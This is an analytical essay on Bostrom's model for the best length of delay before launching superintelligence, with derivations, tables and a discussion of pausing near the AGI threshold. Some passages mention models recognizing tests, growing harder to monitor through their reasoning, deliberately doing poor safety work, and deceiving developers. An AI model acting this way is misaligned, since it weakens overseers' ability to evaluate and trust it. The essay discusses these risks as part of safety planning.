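Results on individual training methods are more encouraging, but it is hard to estimate launch risk from them. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training models directly on cases like those in the test also improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits.

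A company that looked only at the first test would have counted both methods as progress. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Models could therefore misbehave less often on tests and still pose the same risk at launch.

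Research priorities provide some indirect evidence. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how they work. It now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. These changes may have happened because the deeper problems proved slow to solve, as Bostrom's account would predict. But Lindsey also attributes his team's change to the need to investigate ways that models already misbehave.

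The speed of progress also depends on how long researchers expect to have. A team that expects 18 months will choose projects that produce results in that time, and may have few good ideas ready for the fifth year if the pause is extended. A team with ten guaranteed years could start with slower, more ambitious work, and might achieve less in the first year but more in the fifth. If so, extending a one-year pause by a year nine times would remove less risk than announcing a ten-year pause at the start.

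Gan writes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes, and none of the work from 2026 does so either. The claim that each extra year removes fewer percentage points of risk than the last is well supported, because it follows from arithmetic unless research speeds up a great deal or the risk starts very high. The claim that each year also removes a smaller fraction of the remaining risk is plausible but rests on judgment, as does every estimate of that fraction.

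A one-year delay could be far too short if the estimated rate of safety research is wrong. Gan considers a limit on monthly danger close to one that the AI Futures Project has suggested. Safety research would have to cut the danger from the most capable model by a factor of 57 to keep it within that limit. Even if the company put all its computing power into safety, this would take at least 17 months at the estimated rate. It would take at least 34 months if research were half as productive, which is longer than the 30 months allowed by full-speed development plus a one-year delay.

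## How to calculate the best length of delay

For people alive today, the best launch date is the one that gives them the longest average life. Bostrom calculates it with a formula that has four inputs: the launch risk today (p0), the continuous rate of safety progress (r), and the yearly death rates before launch (m0, set at 1/40) and after a successful one (m1, set at 1/1,400).

### From average life to a launch date

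If the launch is t years away and the death rate is a constant m0, a person's chance of living until the launch is e^(−m0·t). This is 88% for a launch in five years and 61% for one in twenty. Adding up the chance of being alive at each point in the wait gives the average time a person lives before the launch, (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0. For a five-year wait, this is 4.7 years rather than five, because some people die before the launch.

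Those who reach the launch survive it with probability 1 − p0·e^(−rt), since the risk has been falling at rate r. They then live another 1/m1 years on average. If the launch fails, they get nothing more. The average number of years a person has left is therefore:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

At the best launch date, a slightly longer wait neither raises nor lowers this average, so its derivative is zero. Let p stand for the launch risk at time t, so that p = p0·e^(−rt). The first term of E(t) has the derivative e^(−m0·t). The second term is a product, and its derivative has one part for the people who die during the wait and another for the falling launch risk. Together they give:

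E′(t) = e^(−m0·t) × [1 − m0(1 − p)/m1 + r·p/m1]

The factor in front of the brackets is always positive, so the brackets must equal zero. Multiplying them by m1 and collecting the terms that contain p gives:

m1 − m0(1 − p) + r·p = 0

(m0 + r) × p = m0 − m1

p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

Replacing p with p0·e^(−rt) and taking logarithms turns this level of risk into a length of time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

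The value in the brackets shrinks steadily as the risk falls, so E(t) has only one peak. If the number inside the logarithm is 1 or less, average life falls from the start, so the best delay is zero.

For example, if the starting risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, r is about 0.105. Then m0 + r is 0.130 and m0 − m1 is 0.0243, so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years.

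### When to stop waiting

The line just before the final formula gives a stopping rule, which is to wait while the launch risk is above (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r) and launch when it falls to that level. The rule comes from comparing the gain and loss from waiting a little longer. At a risk of 18.6%, research lowers the risk by about 2.0 percentage points a year. People die at 2.5% a year, but an early death deprives them of a long life only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 81.4%, so the loss is also about 2.0 points. The remaining difference, less than a tenth of a point, is the value of the extra time people live before the launch.

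If the risk is 30%, research would lower it by about 3.2 percentage points a year, which is more than the yearly loss from waiting of about 1.7 points, so people should wait. If the risk is 10%, research would lower it by only 1.1 points a year, which is less than the loss from waiting of about 2.2 points.

The starting risk doesn't appear in the rule. If two people agree that safety improves by 10% a year, but one puts today's risk at 99% and the other at 50%, both should launch when the risk falls to 18.6%. They differ only in how long that takes, which is 15.9 years for the first and 9.4 for the second. Each doubling of the starting risk adds 6.6 years to the delay, because that is how long the risk takes to halve.

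A commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper worried that following the model could mean delaying forever. If the best delay is three more years today, it might still be three more years when someone runs the model again next year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because the risk will be lower next year. In the example above, a year of work brings the risk down to 45%, and the formula then gives a further delay of 8.4 years.

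*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had already balanced the same two quantities, but with a yearly background risk in place of ordinary deaths. Binder was surprised how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors would have reason to accept even more. Under the stopping rule, an individual has more reason to hurry because their yearly chance of dying is much higher than most estimates of humanity's yearly chance of extinction.

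Gan's model of an AI company has a similar rule. A month's pause is worth taking if it removes more later danger than the company adds by running its existing systems for that month. The comparison doesn't include deaths from disease. This monthly danger falls as researchers learn, so each month of a pause adds less danger than the one before. If research removes 8.3% of the danger each month, a 12-month pause adds only as much danger as seven and a half months at the initial level. In Bostrom's basic model, the danger of waiting doesn't fall, because people keep dying at the same rate however much researchers learn.

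Gan's rule is exact only if the company, after the pause, resumes on the path it would have followed without one. But he points out that computing power keeps growing, so a company that waits will have more of it when it resumes. Bostrom's formula relies on a similar assumption, that waiting changes only the launch date and the risk.

### Very slow and very fast progress

The table shows how the best delay depends on the speed of safety progress when the starting risk is 50%. An immediate launch would give an average of 700 more years of life.

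| Risk removed each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Best delay | Average years of life at the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.3% | None | 700 |
| 5% | 31.8% | 8.8 years | 774 |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years | 910 |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years | 1,059 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 |

The best delay is longest when researchers reduce the risk at a moderate speed. If the risk starts at 50% and they remove only 1% of it each year, the first year lowers it to 49.5%. That half a percentage point doesn't make up for the people who die in the meantime, so it is best to launch at once. If they remove 90% each year, the first year lowers the risk to 5%. Most of the remaining work then takes less than another year, so there is no benefit in waiting a decade. With the same starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile only if progress is faster than about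 2.3% a year, and the best delay peaks at 9.6 years when progress is about 7.5% a year.

A short best delay can therefore mean either that waiting achieves very little or that it achieves a great deal, so its length alone doesn't show how much people would lose by skipping it. At 5% a year, the best delay is 8.8 years and gives people an average of 74 more years of life. At 90% a year, it is less than two years and gives them 630 more.

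The best delay also varies with the starting risk, as these results from Bostrom's larger table show:

| Starting risk | 1% removed each year | 10% removed each year | 50% removed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years |
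| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |

One figure here differs from the published one. For a risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives 31.4 years, but Bostrom prints 14.3, which repeats the figure for a risk of 80%. A commenter who programmed the formula found the mistake.

Delays of several decades make sense only if the starting risk is very high and progress in reducing it is slow. A 20% starting risk would alarm most people, but it justifies only an eight-month wait even if research cuts it by 10% a year. This is because, at the death rate Bostrom uses, 2.5% of people would die in each year of waiting, while the first year of research would lower the launch risk by only two percentage points.

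In the model, never launching is best only if research makes no progress at all. The formula doesn't apply in that case because it would divide by zero, and the choice is again between launching now and never launching, with a break-even risk of about 97%. Steady progress, however slow, eventually brings the risk down to the stopping level. At a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, that takes 58 years.

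### What a wrong date costs

Hitting the best date exactly matters less than its precision suggests. The next table uses the earlier example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year.

| Delay in years | Chance of living until launch | Launch risk | Chance of surviving both | Average years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 700 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 45.0% | 53.6% | 752 |
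| 2 | 95.1% | 40.5% | 56.6% | 794 |
| 5 | 88.2% | 29.5% | 62.2% | 875 |
| 9.4 | 79.1% | 18.6% | 64.4% | 910 |
| 15 | 68.7% | 10.3% | 61.7% | 876 |
| 20 | 60.7% | 6.1% | 57.0% | 813 |
| 30 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 46.2% | 668 |

The first five years of delay provide about 84% of the possible gain, and the first year provides a quarter. Someone who could secure only a five-year pause would therefore lose fairly little compared with the full nine years. At the nine-year peak, adding or removing a year of delay changes the average by less than two years of life.

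Launching too late also shortens average life less than launching too early by the same amount. Launching five years before the best date lowers average life by about 46 years, compared with 28 years for launching five years after it. But a delay of more than about 28 years gives people a shorter average life than launching immediately.

Waiting 15 years instead of 9.4 nearly halves the risk of extinction, from 18.6% to 10.3%, and shortens average life by less than 4%. Anyone with a modest further reason to avoid extinction would probably choose the longer wait. The commenter who found the misprint made a similar calculation for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect 1,008 more years of life.

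These losses are small only compared with an average of 900 years. The outcomes of a 9.4-year and a 15-year delay differ by 34 years of life per person, nearly as much as the 40 years that people can expect without superintelligence. The peak is flat only if we accept that a successful launch would bring lives of 1,400 years.

In the preface to the forum version, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on specific numbers. That is reasonable for the exact date, since the curve is fairly flat near its peak. But in this example, the choice between no delay and several years of delay matters a great deal, and it depends on the same uncertain numbers.

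### Discounting later years

So far, the calculation has counted a year of life in the year 3000 as much as a year of life next year. Many people care less about later years simply because they are later, which economists call pure time preference. Bostrom models this with a discount rate, ρ (rho). At a rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. The rate doesn't include the chance that the person dies before then, because the death rates already cover that.

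Discounting shrinks the value of later years in the same way that mortality shrinks the chance of living to see them. Adding ρ to both death rates therefore gives the discounted number of years:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)t))/(m0 + ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)t) × (1 − p)/(m1 + ρ)

Taking the derivative as before, setting it to zero and multiplying by m1 + ρ gives:

(m1 + ρ) − (m0 + ρ)(1 − p) + r·p = 0

The two ρ terms that are not multiplied by p cancel, which leaves:

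(m0 + ρ + r) × p = m0 − m1

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + ρ + r)/(m0 − m1)]

This agrees with the final formula in Bostrom's appendix. One of his intermediate lines puts the factor e^(−rt) on the wrong side of the equation, so solving that line as printed gives a negative delay. The mistake doesn't affect his results.

In the example with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the stopping level from 18.6% to 15.1% and lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Without discounting, a successful launch is worth 1,400 years of life, 35 times the 40 years people would have without AI. With discounting, it is worth 32.6 discounted years against 18.2, less than twice as much. People therefore have less reason to hurry towards the launch and more reason to protect the years they would have anyway.

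When progress is slow, discounting can greatly change the best length of delay. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once without discounting, but to wait 29 years with it. Under discounting, waiting 29 years is worth 18.6 discounted years, compared with 18.2 for never launching and 16.3 for launching at once. A person with this discount rate therefore has good reason not to launch now, but very little reason to prefer launching later to never launching.

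In the most extreme case in Bostrom's discounted table, the starting risk is 99%, safety progress is 0.1% a year, and the best delay is 825 years. At his death rate, about nine of today's 8.3 billion people would still be alive by then.

### If life after launch is better

A successful launch could make life better as well as longer. With q0 and q1 again standing for the quality of a year of life before and after launch, the risk at which to launch becomes:

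p = [(m0 + ρ) − (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)]/(m0 + ρ + r)

If life is equally good before and after, this reduces to the discounted rule above. If life after launch is better, people should accept a higher risk and launch sooner. How much sooner depends on the discount rate, as the best delays for the same example show:

| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
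| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Without discounting, doubling the quality of life after launch shortens the best delay by only about seven weeks. People already have so much to gain from surviving until the launch that a larger gain hardly changes how long they should wait.

Discounting makes the best launch date later if quality of life stays the same, but earlier if it doubles. If a launch only makes life longer, most of its benefits come in the distant future, after the years people would have lived anyway, so impatient people give them little weight. If it also makes life better, some benefits begin on the first day, and impatient people want those soon.

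Discounting favors an earlier launch if q1/q0, the ratio of quality of life after launch to quality of life before it, is above 1 + (m0 − m1)/r, and a later launch if it is below. With progress of 10% a year, the threshold is 1.23, so life after launch would have to be more than 23% better for discounting to favor launching earlier. With progress of 1% a year, it would have to be about 3.4 times as good. Equally impatient people can therefore disagree about whether impatience is a reason to hurry if they expect different benefits from superintelligence.

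Even an infinitely better life would not justify launching at every level of risk. As q1 grows without limit, the risk at which to launch rises only to (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r). In the example with a 3% discount rate, that limit is 34%, so the best delay is still 3.6 years. Someone offered an infinitely good life should care mainly about the chance of getting it. At a risk of 50%, a little more research raises that chance by enough to outweigh both deaths during the wait and discounting.

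### Risk aversion

The averages so far leave out people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Bostrom includes it by using a standard function, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), in which the value of x years of life is proportional to x^(1−γ). Jones also uses γ, but for the falling value of extra consumption.

Bostrom mainly uses a γ of 0.26, which comes from studies in health economics. With this γ, doubling a person's remaining life adds 67% to its value instead of 100%. The person would risk immediate death for a doubled life only if the chance of success were above 60%.

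This version has no simple formula for the best delay. For each possible launch date, Bostrom calculates how much life a person would have if the launch failed and if it succeeded, converts both amounts into values, and weights them by their probabilities. He then picks the date with the highest total. He counts years after launch as twice as good as years before it and applies the 3% discount rate. If the launch comes after 8.4 years, a person has the equivalent of about 7 years of life if it fails and 48 if it succeeds.

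That date is the best one, while the best delay for someone without risk aversion is 6.7 years. The launch risk falls from 24.7% to 20.6%. Risk-averse people wait longer because the launch becomes safer and because they are sure to have had some more years even if it fails.

Other plausible values of γ make little difference. The best delay is 7.7 years when γ is 0.15 and 9.0 years when it is 0.35. Bostrom also tries another common function, in which risk aversion depends on absolute amounts of life, and gets 7.4 years.

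The results might change more if people lose interest in very long lives faster than these functions imply. Without discounting, a γ of 0.26 makes the 900th year of remaining life worth about 45% as much as the 40th. The studies cover ordinary lifespans, so they are only weak evidence of how people would value years that far away.

The risk-averse version also oddly gives a best delay of three days when the starting risk is 20% and progress is 0.1% a year, although research achieves almost nothing in that time. This happens because the function counts only the years a person has left. Someone who dies at once has zero, and the first few days beyond zero are extremely valuable.

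This revives the commenter's worry that the advice could repeat forever. After the three days pass, the same calculation starts again from zero and yields another short wait. People could avoid this by keeping to their original plan or by counting the years they have already lived, which would make three more days matter far less.

### Shorter lives and lower death rates

The best delay depends heavily on how far a successful launch would extend life. If people would live another 60 years on average instead of 1,400, the risk at which to launch falls from 18.6% to 6.4%, and the best delay rises from 9.4 to 19.5 years. An immediate launch would then give people an average of 30 more years, less than the 40 years they can expect without a launch. For almost the first four years, until the risk fell below one in three, launching would be worse than never launching. Launching at the best date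 would give an average of about 50 years.

Raising the figure above 1,400 years makes hardly any difference. Another commenter on the forum version objected that Bostrom could have picked a million or a billion years, and that the model would then recommend launching immediately in all but extreme cases. That is true if the only choice is between launching now and never launching, but not if the choice is when to launch. In the example, the best delay would be 9.1 years even if people lived forever after a successful launch, 11.2 years if they lived another 200 years, and 13.9 years if they lived another 100. Bostrom's result therefore requires AI to do much more than cure a few major diseases, but it doesn't require lives of many centuries.

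The death rate before launch matters more. Bostrom's 2.5% is too high for the next few years, so fewer people would die during a delay than his figure implies. The stopping rule still works when the death rate changes over time, as long as m0 is the rate at the moment of decision. With the more realistic rate used earlier, which starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year, the best delay in the example rises from 9.4 to about 15 years, and the launch risk at that date is about 10%. The best delay is about 17 years if the death rate rises by 2% a year, and about 19 if it rises by 0.5%.

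On these assumptions, with the death rate rising by 3.8% a year, a five-year pause captures about 64% of the possible gain instead of 84%. A pause of 9.4 years, Bostrom's figure, would still capture about 90%.

The correction also affects the results when the model includes discounting and better lives after launch. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 10 years. So Bostrom's conclusion that delays should mostly be in single digits is less secure than his tables suggest, at least when the starting risk is high and progress is moderate. The correction matters less when progress is fast, because most of the risk reduction happens before many people have died.

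An average death rate also hides large differences between people. If each person's death rate stays constant, an 80-year-old with eight years left should want an immediate launch even at a risk of 50%. Someone with 20 years left should want to wait 4.3 years, and a child with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years. A real child would want to wait even longer, since very few children will die in the next few decades.

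Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or sick, would shorten the best delay. He expects the effects of people's concern for their families to roughly cancel out, because a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might accept an earlier one for hers.

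## Why pause close to the capability threshold

In the formulas so far, safety research is equally productive whenever it happens. If it goes much faster once AGI exists, a year's delay at that point removes far more risk than a year's delay now, and both lead to about the same number of deaths. In that case, people should save most of the delay until AGI exists.

For that reason, Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full use. A plan's capability threshold is the level of ability at which, under the plan, developers should stop scaling and work on safety.

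### The surgical pause

The idea is older than Bostrom's paper. In October 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought*. He asked when the six-month halt requested by the open letter would be most useful. Most people in the debate thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, so an immediate halt might change nothing. Alignment researchers also work better when they have more advanced models to experiment on. So the best time for the pause is probably just before someone builds dangerous AI.

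Alexander based the length of the pause on the leader's head start over competitors. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could pause for almost two years and still finish first. A single leading company could do this without any agreement, though cooperation would give it more time.

The plan depends on how close developers are to dangerous AI and how large their lead is, and they might not know either. Supporters advised being very cautious about both. Alexander thought the proposal was more a plea to be strategic about when to pause than a worked-out plan.

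His rule gives the longest pause that competitors allow, but the best pause may be shorter. If safety research slows down sharply after the first year, launching in the second year could be better for people alive today, even if the leader could wait longer without being overtaken.

### Bostrom's two phases

Bostrom turns the idea into a model with two phases. Phase 1 is the time until developers could deploy AGI, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. He tries Phase 1 lengths of zero, five, ten and twenty years, with research removing 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. He divides the pause into four stages:

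| Stage of the pause | Length | Risk removed per year | What researchers are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening burst | 0.3 years | 70% | Studying the real system for the first time |
| Fast stage | 1 year | 25% | Working on harder problems with help from advanced AI |
| Moderate stage | 5 years | 5% or 10% | Working at about the same speed as before AGI |
| Slow tail | No limit | 2% | Doing fundamental research or designing new kinds of system |

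The launch risk is p0 × e^(−(r1·t1 + r2·t2 + ...)), where each t is the time spent in a stage and each r is the continuous rate of progress in that stage.

The burst reduces risk at a yearly rate of 70%, but it lasts less than four months, so it removes only about 30% of the risk. The burst and the fast stage together remove 48%, which lowers a 50% risk to 26%. Still, a month of the burst removes as large a share of the risk as eleven months of research at 10% a year.

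### A worked example

Suppose AGI becomes available today with a launch risk of 50%, and research removes 50% of the risk per year in the fast stage, twice the rate Bostrom assumes, and 10% per year in the moderate stage. The table compares the benefit and the harm of waiting one more month at the start of each stage. It uses Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year and no discounting.

| Years since AGI became available | Launch risk | Risk removed by another month | Loss from another month |
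|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 4.8 points | 0.10 points |
| 0.3 | 34.8% | 2.0 points | 0.13 points |
| 1.3 | 17.4% | 0.15 points | 0.17 points |
| 6.3 | 10.3% | 0.02 points | 0.18 points |

The best pause is 1.3 years. Until then, each month of research does far more good than harm. When the moderate stage begins, research slows so much that another month of it no longer makes up for the deaths during that month. The stopping rule gives the same answer. At the moderate stage's rate of 10% a year, people should launch once the risk is below 18.6%, and by then it is already down to 17.4%.

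With a starting risk of 80%, the risk is still 27.9% after 1.3 years, so the best pause lasts until it reaches 18.6%, at 5.1 years. With a starting risk of 95%, the risk is still 19.5% at the end of the moderate stage. Research then slows to 2% a year and waiting is no longer worthwhile, so the best pause is 6.3 years.

These lengths are sensitive to how long the fast progress lasts. If research in the fast stage removes 25% of the risk, as Bostrom assumes, the best pause for a 50% starting risk grows from 1.3 to 4.5 years.

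The best pause length also depends on the death rate. In the original example, it increases from 1.3 years to 6.3 with the more realistic, rising death rate used earlier. But a 1.3-year pause would still provide about 90% of the possible gain, so the case for pausing through the period of fast progress is much stronger than the case for any exact length.

### What Bostrom's results show

Bostrom's own results also include a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after launch, and some risk aversion. These are some of the best pauses that Bostrom calculates, counted from when AGI becomes available:

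| Years until AGI | Yearly progress before AGI and in the moderate stage | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Risk today 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0 | 10% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
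| 10 | 10% | None | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 10% | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The pauses are shorter when AGI is further away, because researchers have already removed much of the risk by the time it arrives. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 10% a year, it is about 12% after twenty years.

The same few pause lengths recur because research in the model changes speed abruptly between stages. In the full results, Bostrom finds a pause worthwhile in 44 cases, and in 32 of them it lasts 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, ending exactly when one stage gives way to the next. If research slowed gradually, the best lengths would vary more.

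None of the pauses in the full set is longer than 6.3 years, even with a starting risk of 99%, but the risk at launch can remain high. If the risk starts at 95% and research in the moderate stage removes 5% a year, the launch would still have a 38% chance of killing everyone. Launching is optimal in the model at that point because the assumption is that research will remove only 2% of that risk in the following year. Someone who expected fundamental research to go better than that would have a strong reason to keep waiting.

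### Would research really speed up?

Bostrom argues that safety research is likely to advance in a burst once AGI exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems without knowing which algorithms and designs will produce AGI. Once they have the real system, they can run it in a restricted environment, look for failures while slowly raising its capability, and test oversight methods on it.

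The system could also do safety research. A company that stops scaling can move its AI systems from capability research to safety research. The more capable those systems are when scaling stops, the more each month of the pause should achieve.

People disagreed in 2023 about whether alignment researchers needed better models. According to *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, argued that theorizing before interesting AI systems existed had led the field into dead ends, and gave Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example. Daniel Filan replied that the book had got some things right and had even described something like the direction of modern research. Alexander had spoken to only a handful of alignment researchers, but they told him they still had as much work as they could handle with GPT-4. If researchers already have that much to study, a better model will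 not necessarily speed them up.

Evidence from 2026 supports parts of Bostrom's account. If METR's reviewers are right that Anthropic's models pose little risk mainly because their abilities are limited, researchers can't learn from those models every way a more dangerous system might fail, so they should have a lot to learn from the more dangerous system itself. But stronger systems may also be harder to study, because the newest models are already getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

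METR's assessment of Anthropic's models suggests that AI is starting to automate research before AGI arrives. If this automation keeps growing, safety research will speed up gradually during the last years of Phase 1 and jump less when AGI arrives than it does in Bostrom's model. That would weaken the case for hurrying through those years.

Gan's model provides a rough check on the speeds. In it, 20 times the computing power makes safety research only 2.7 times faster. If research removes 10% of the risk per year before AGI, making it 2.7 times faster raises that to 25%, the rate Bostrom assumes for the fast stage. The burst would need research to go more than eleven times faster. On Gan's assumptions, extra resources alone could not achieve that, so most of the burst would have to come from studying the real system.

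The AI Futures Project's estimates, as Gan reads them, imply that a 12-month pause removes 47% of the risk, close to the 43% that Bostrom's rates imply. Both sets of numbers come from judgment, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

Additional AI help is also worth less if people can't trust it. A misaligned system might do poor safety work on purpose, so researchers would have to check conclusions they could not easily have reached themselves. Checking could take up much of the time the system saved.

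If there were no burst and research removed 10% of the risk every year, a one-year pause would reduce the risk by the same fraction whenever it came. So uncertainty about the burst is not in itself a reason to pause early. An early pause would be better if researchers learned less from AGI than from today's models, or if developers would probably fail to pause later.

### Speeding up the years before AGI

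"Slow to berth" only requires a pause after AGI becomes available. "Swift to harbor" adds that it can be worth reaching AGI sooner to make room for the pause. Bostrom tests this by choosing the lengths of both phases together, which he calls joint optimization.

The next table shows how the two claims differ if the risk is 50% today, AGI is five years away, and research removes 10% of the risk each year until then. During the pause, the risk falls at Bostrom's rates.

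| Plan | AGI available after | Launch after | Launch risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch as soon as AGI is available | 5 years | 5 years | 29.5% |
| Pause for 1.3 years after AGI | 5 years | 6.3 years | 15.4% |
| Reach AGI 1.3 years sooner, then pause for 1.3 years | 3.7 years | 5 years | 17.7% |
| Reach AGI 1.3 years sooner and don't pause | 3.7 years | 3.7 years | 33.9% |

The third plan launches on the same date as the first, so no additional people die waiting, but the launch risk is about 12 points lower. It replaces 1.3 years of slow research before AGI with 1.3 years of fast research afterwards. A pause without speeding up makes the launch slightly safer still, but people have to wait longer.

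When developers can shorten Phase 1 as much as they like, the best launch date is usually earlier than the default. Bostrom finds this in 34 of the 42 cases where there is any time to save. In one, where AGI is twenty years away and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch almost nineteen years ahead of schedule.

Some results don't require developing AGI as fast as possible. In the table's example, Bostrom's best launch date is about four years from now. Developers could build AGI immediately and pause for the whole four years, or reach it after 2.8 years and pause for 1.3. Both plans launch on the same date, and they carry the same risk because research in this example goes equally fast before AGI and in the moderate stage.

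Larger accelerations make extinction more likely. Suppose AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk of extinction, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before AGI. Building AGI immediately and then pausing for 1.3 years before launch gives a 26% risk, while taking the full ten years and then pausing for 1.3 years gives 16%. At Bostrom's death rate, the fast plan is still better for people alive today, because it gives them a 72% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 64% under the slow plan.

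With the more realistic death rate, the slow plan is better, at 76% against 73%. The fast plan is better again if people discount later years at 3% and expect life after launch to be twice as good. So the case for speeding up by a decade depends on people's impatience for a better life as well as on preventing deaths.

Hurrying also leaves less time to prepare. In the model, the pause brings the same burst of progress whether researchers have had ten years to get ready or none. In practice, with less preparation, researchers would have fewer methods to try on the new system, and governments would have had less time to decide who should oversee it. An acceleration of 1.3 years would change the conclusion only if the lost preparation made the pause much less effective. The pause in the table removes 48% of the risk, and the third plan is safer than the first as long as the pause removes more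 than 13%. But a developer that skipped ten years of preparation might lose most of the burst.

A greater danger is that developers speed up and then don't pause. This is the worst plan in the table, with a launch risk of 33.9%. Speeding up has the advantage of an earlier launch, but if a pause is equally likely whether or not developers speed up, it makes the launch more dangerous with or without the pause. Speeding up makes the launch safer only if it makes room for a pause that would not otherwise happen, for example because a competitor will launch on a certain date regardless.

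Häggström fears that AI executives will treat the paper as a reason to hurry. This fear is reasonable because companies have commercial reasons to follow the first half of "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and ignore the second.

Bostrom puts more weight on the pause than on when AGI arrives. He thinks the arrival date is hard to change much because it depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. Company leaders and governments may have more control over what happens afterward. He also expects small changes in the length of the pause to matter more than similar changes in the time before it.

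### Where to stop

Bostrom places the threshold at the point where developers could deploy AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, sets a more specific threshold. In their summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox describe a pause at "top-expert-dominating AI", which works like human experts but faster and more cheaply. Vast numbers of these systems would then do alignment research before anyone built superintelligence.

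According to the interview summary, alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. That is compatible with Bostrom's burst, which lasts 3.6 months and leaves 70% of the risk in place. But Kokotajlo doesn't expect researchers to solve the problem in time, and the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if they fail.

A company that leads by only a few months, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, has to choose more carefully when to pause. A sensible default is to stop scaling when its AI is capable enough to take over safety research, even if the company can't yet trust it to do so. If the company stops much earlier, the AI can do less of the research. If it stops much later, the AI is more dangerous, and people may be unable to check its research fast enough to benefit from its greater ability.

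The company would spend most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and better at safety research. It should save some of the lead, because the AI will need time to design safe successors after it takes over that research.

The company should stop earlier if it can't keep the AI under control all the way to the default threshold, or if its lead is large enough to pause twice. Poor security can also be a reason to stop earlier. If competitors advance mainly by stealing the company's models and methods, slowing down also slows them, so the company loses little of its lead.

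There are also reasons to continue past the default threshold. The AI's limited ability, rather than the time people need to check the research, may be holding back safety work. The company may have a reliable way to stop a more capable AI from deceiving it. It might also need a stronger AI for a different plan, such as enhancing human intelligence so that people can stay in charge for longer.

The threshold is hard to define because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. Safety research includes conceptual problems whose answers are hard to check, and AI may learn to solve these later than other problems. By the time it can take over safety research, it may already be extremely good at designing more powerful AI. A threshold based only on AI's ability to do safety research could therefore come too late.

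### Missing the threshold

Developers might also recognize the threshold only after they have passed it. They can reduce this risk by basing the pause on tests of ability instead of a date or an amount of computing power. For example, they could pause when a model can complete most of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers. They should set the limit well below the level they fear, because tests can miss abilities and models may detect a test. They also need to keep testing during the pause, since better algorithms can make an existing model more capable without a larger training run.

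This kind of caution shortens average life far less than missing the threshold would. Suppose developers in the worked example take six months longer over the last stretch before AGI, testing each model before they train the next. If research still removes 10% of the risk per year, the risk at launch falls from 17.4% to 16.5%. Average life falls by about a year and a half, out of 1,120 years. If they missed the threshold and launched without a pause, average life would be only 700 years. The extra six months are therefore worthwhile if they make missing the threshold even half a percentage point less likely.

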